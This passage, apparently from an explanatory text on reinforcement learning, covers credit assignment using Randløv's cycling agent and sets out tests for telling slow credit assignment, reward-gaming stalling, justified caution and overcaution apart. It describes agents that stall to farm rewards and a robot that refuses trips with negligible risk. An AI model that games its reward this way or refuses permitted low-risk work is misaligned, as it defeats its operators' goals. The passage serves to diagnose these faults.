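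An agent may also reach the goal often but fail to connect it with its earlier actions. Randløv (1998) explains the difficulty in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article on teaching a computer to cycle. The agent turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over. It gets a penalty but isn't told which turn caused the fall. Her agent learned to balance from such penalties alone, after about 500 falls on average. Its longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres, and training stopped once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

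The method keeps a fading record of recent actions and gives more blame to the most recent ones. Randløv writes that the record typically loses half its strength in about 35 steps. An action 35 steps before a fall gets half as much blame as the last one, and an action 350 steps before gets about a thousandth. A delivery robot with a similar record would learn very little from a handover six minutes after the turn that made it possible. To test for this, the engineer can shorten the route or lengthen the record while keeping the reward the same. An agent that was slow to assign credit should improve, while one that gains by stalling should keep stalling and may get better at it.

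Caution is harder to judge, because a cautious agent can also earn more than the prompt policy. It does so by avoiding penalties that the prompt policy would sometimes incur, whereas a staller collects extra rewards for lawful steps. The prompt policy therefore has to run many times, including on days with heavy traffic, or its average won't include its rare crashes. Justified waiting also tends to end when the reason for it ends. For example, a cautious robot might wait 40 seconds for a pedestrian and then drive on. Over a hundred runs, its waiting time should depend on the number of pedestrians, not on the time limit.

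A robot that has a reason to be cautious can still be too cautious, for example if it refuses a trip with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a minor violation. Knox and colleagues' check on acceptable risk shows whether the penalties are too large.

Finally, the task may be impossible within the rules. In that case nobody can write a policy that reaches the goal promptly without breaking them, but in a large environment, failing to write one proves little. The engineer can get a firmer answer from a small model by deleting every forbidden move and having the program search for any remaining route to the goal. In the corridor with the forbidden strip, it finds none. An agent that waits there is following the rule in the only way it can, and adjusting the compliance reward would at most lead it to break the rule.
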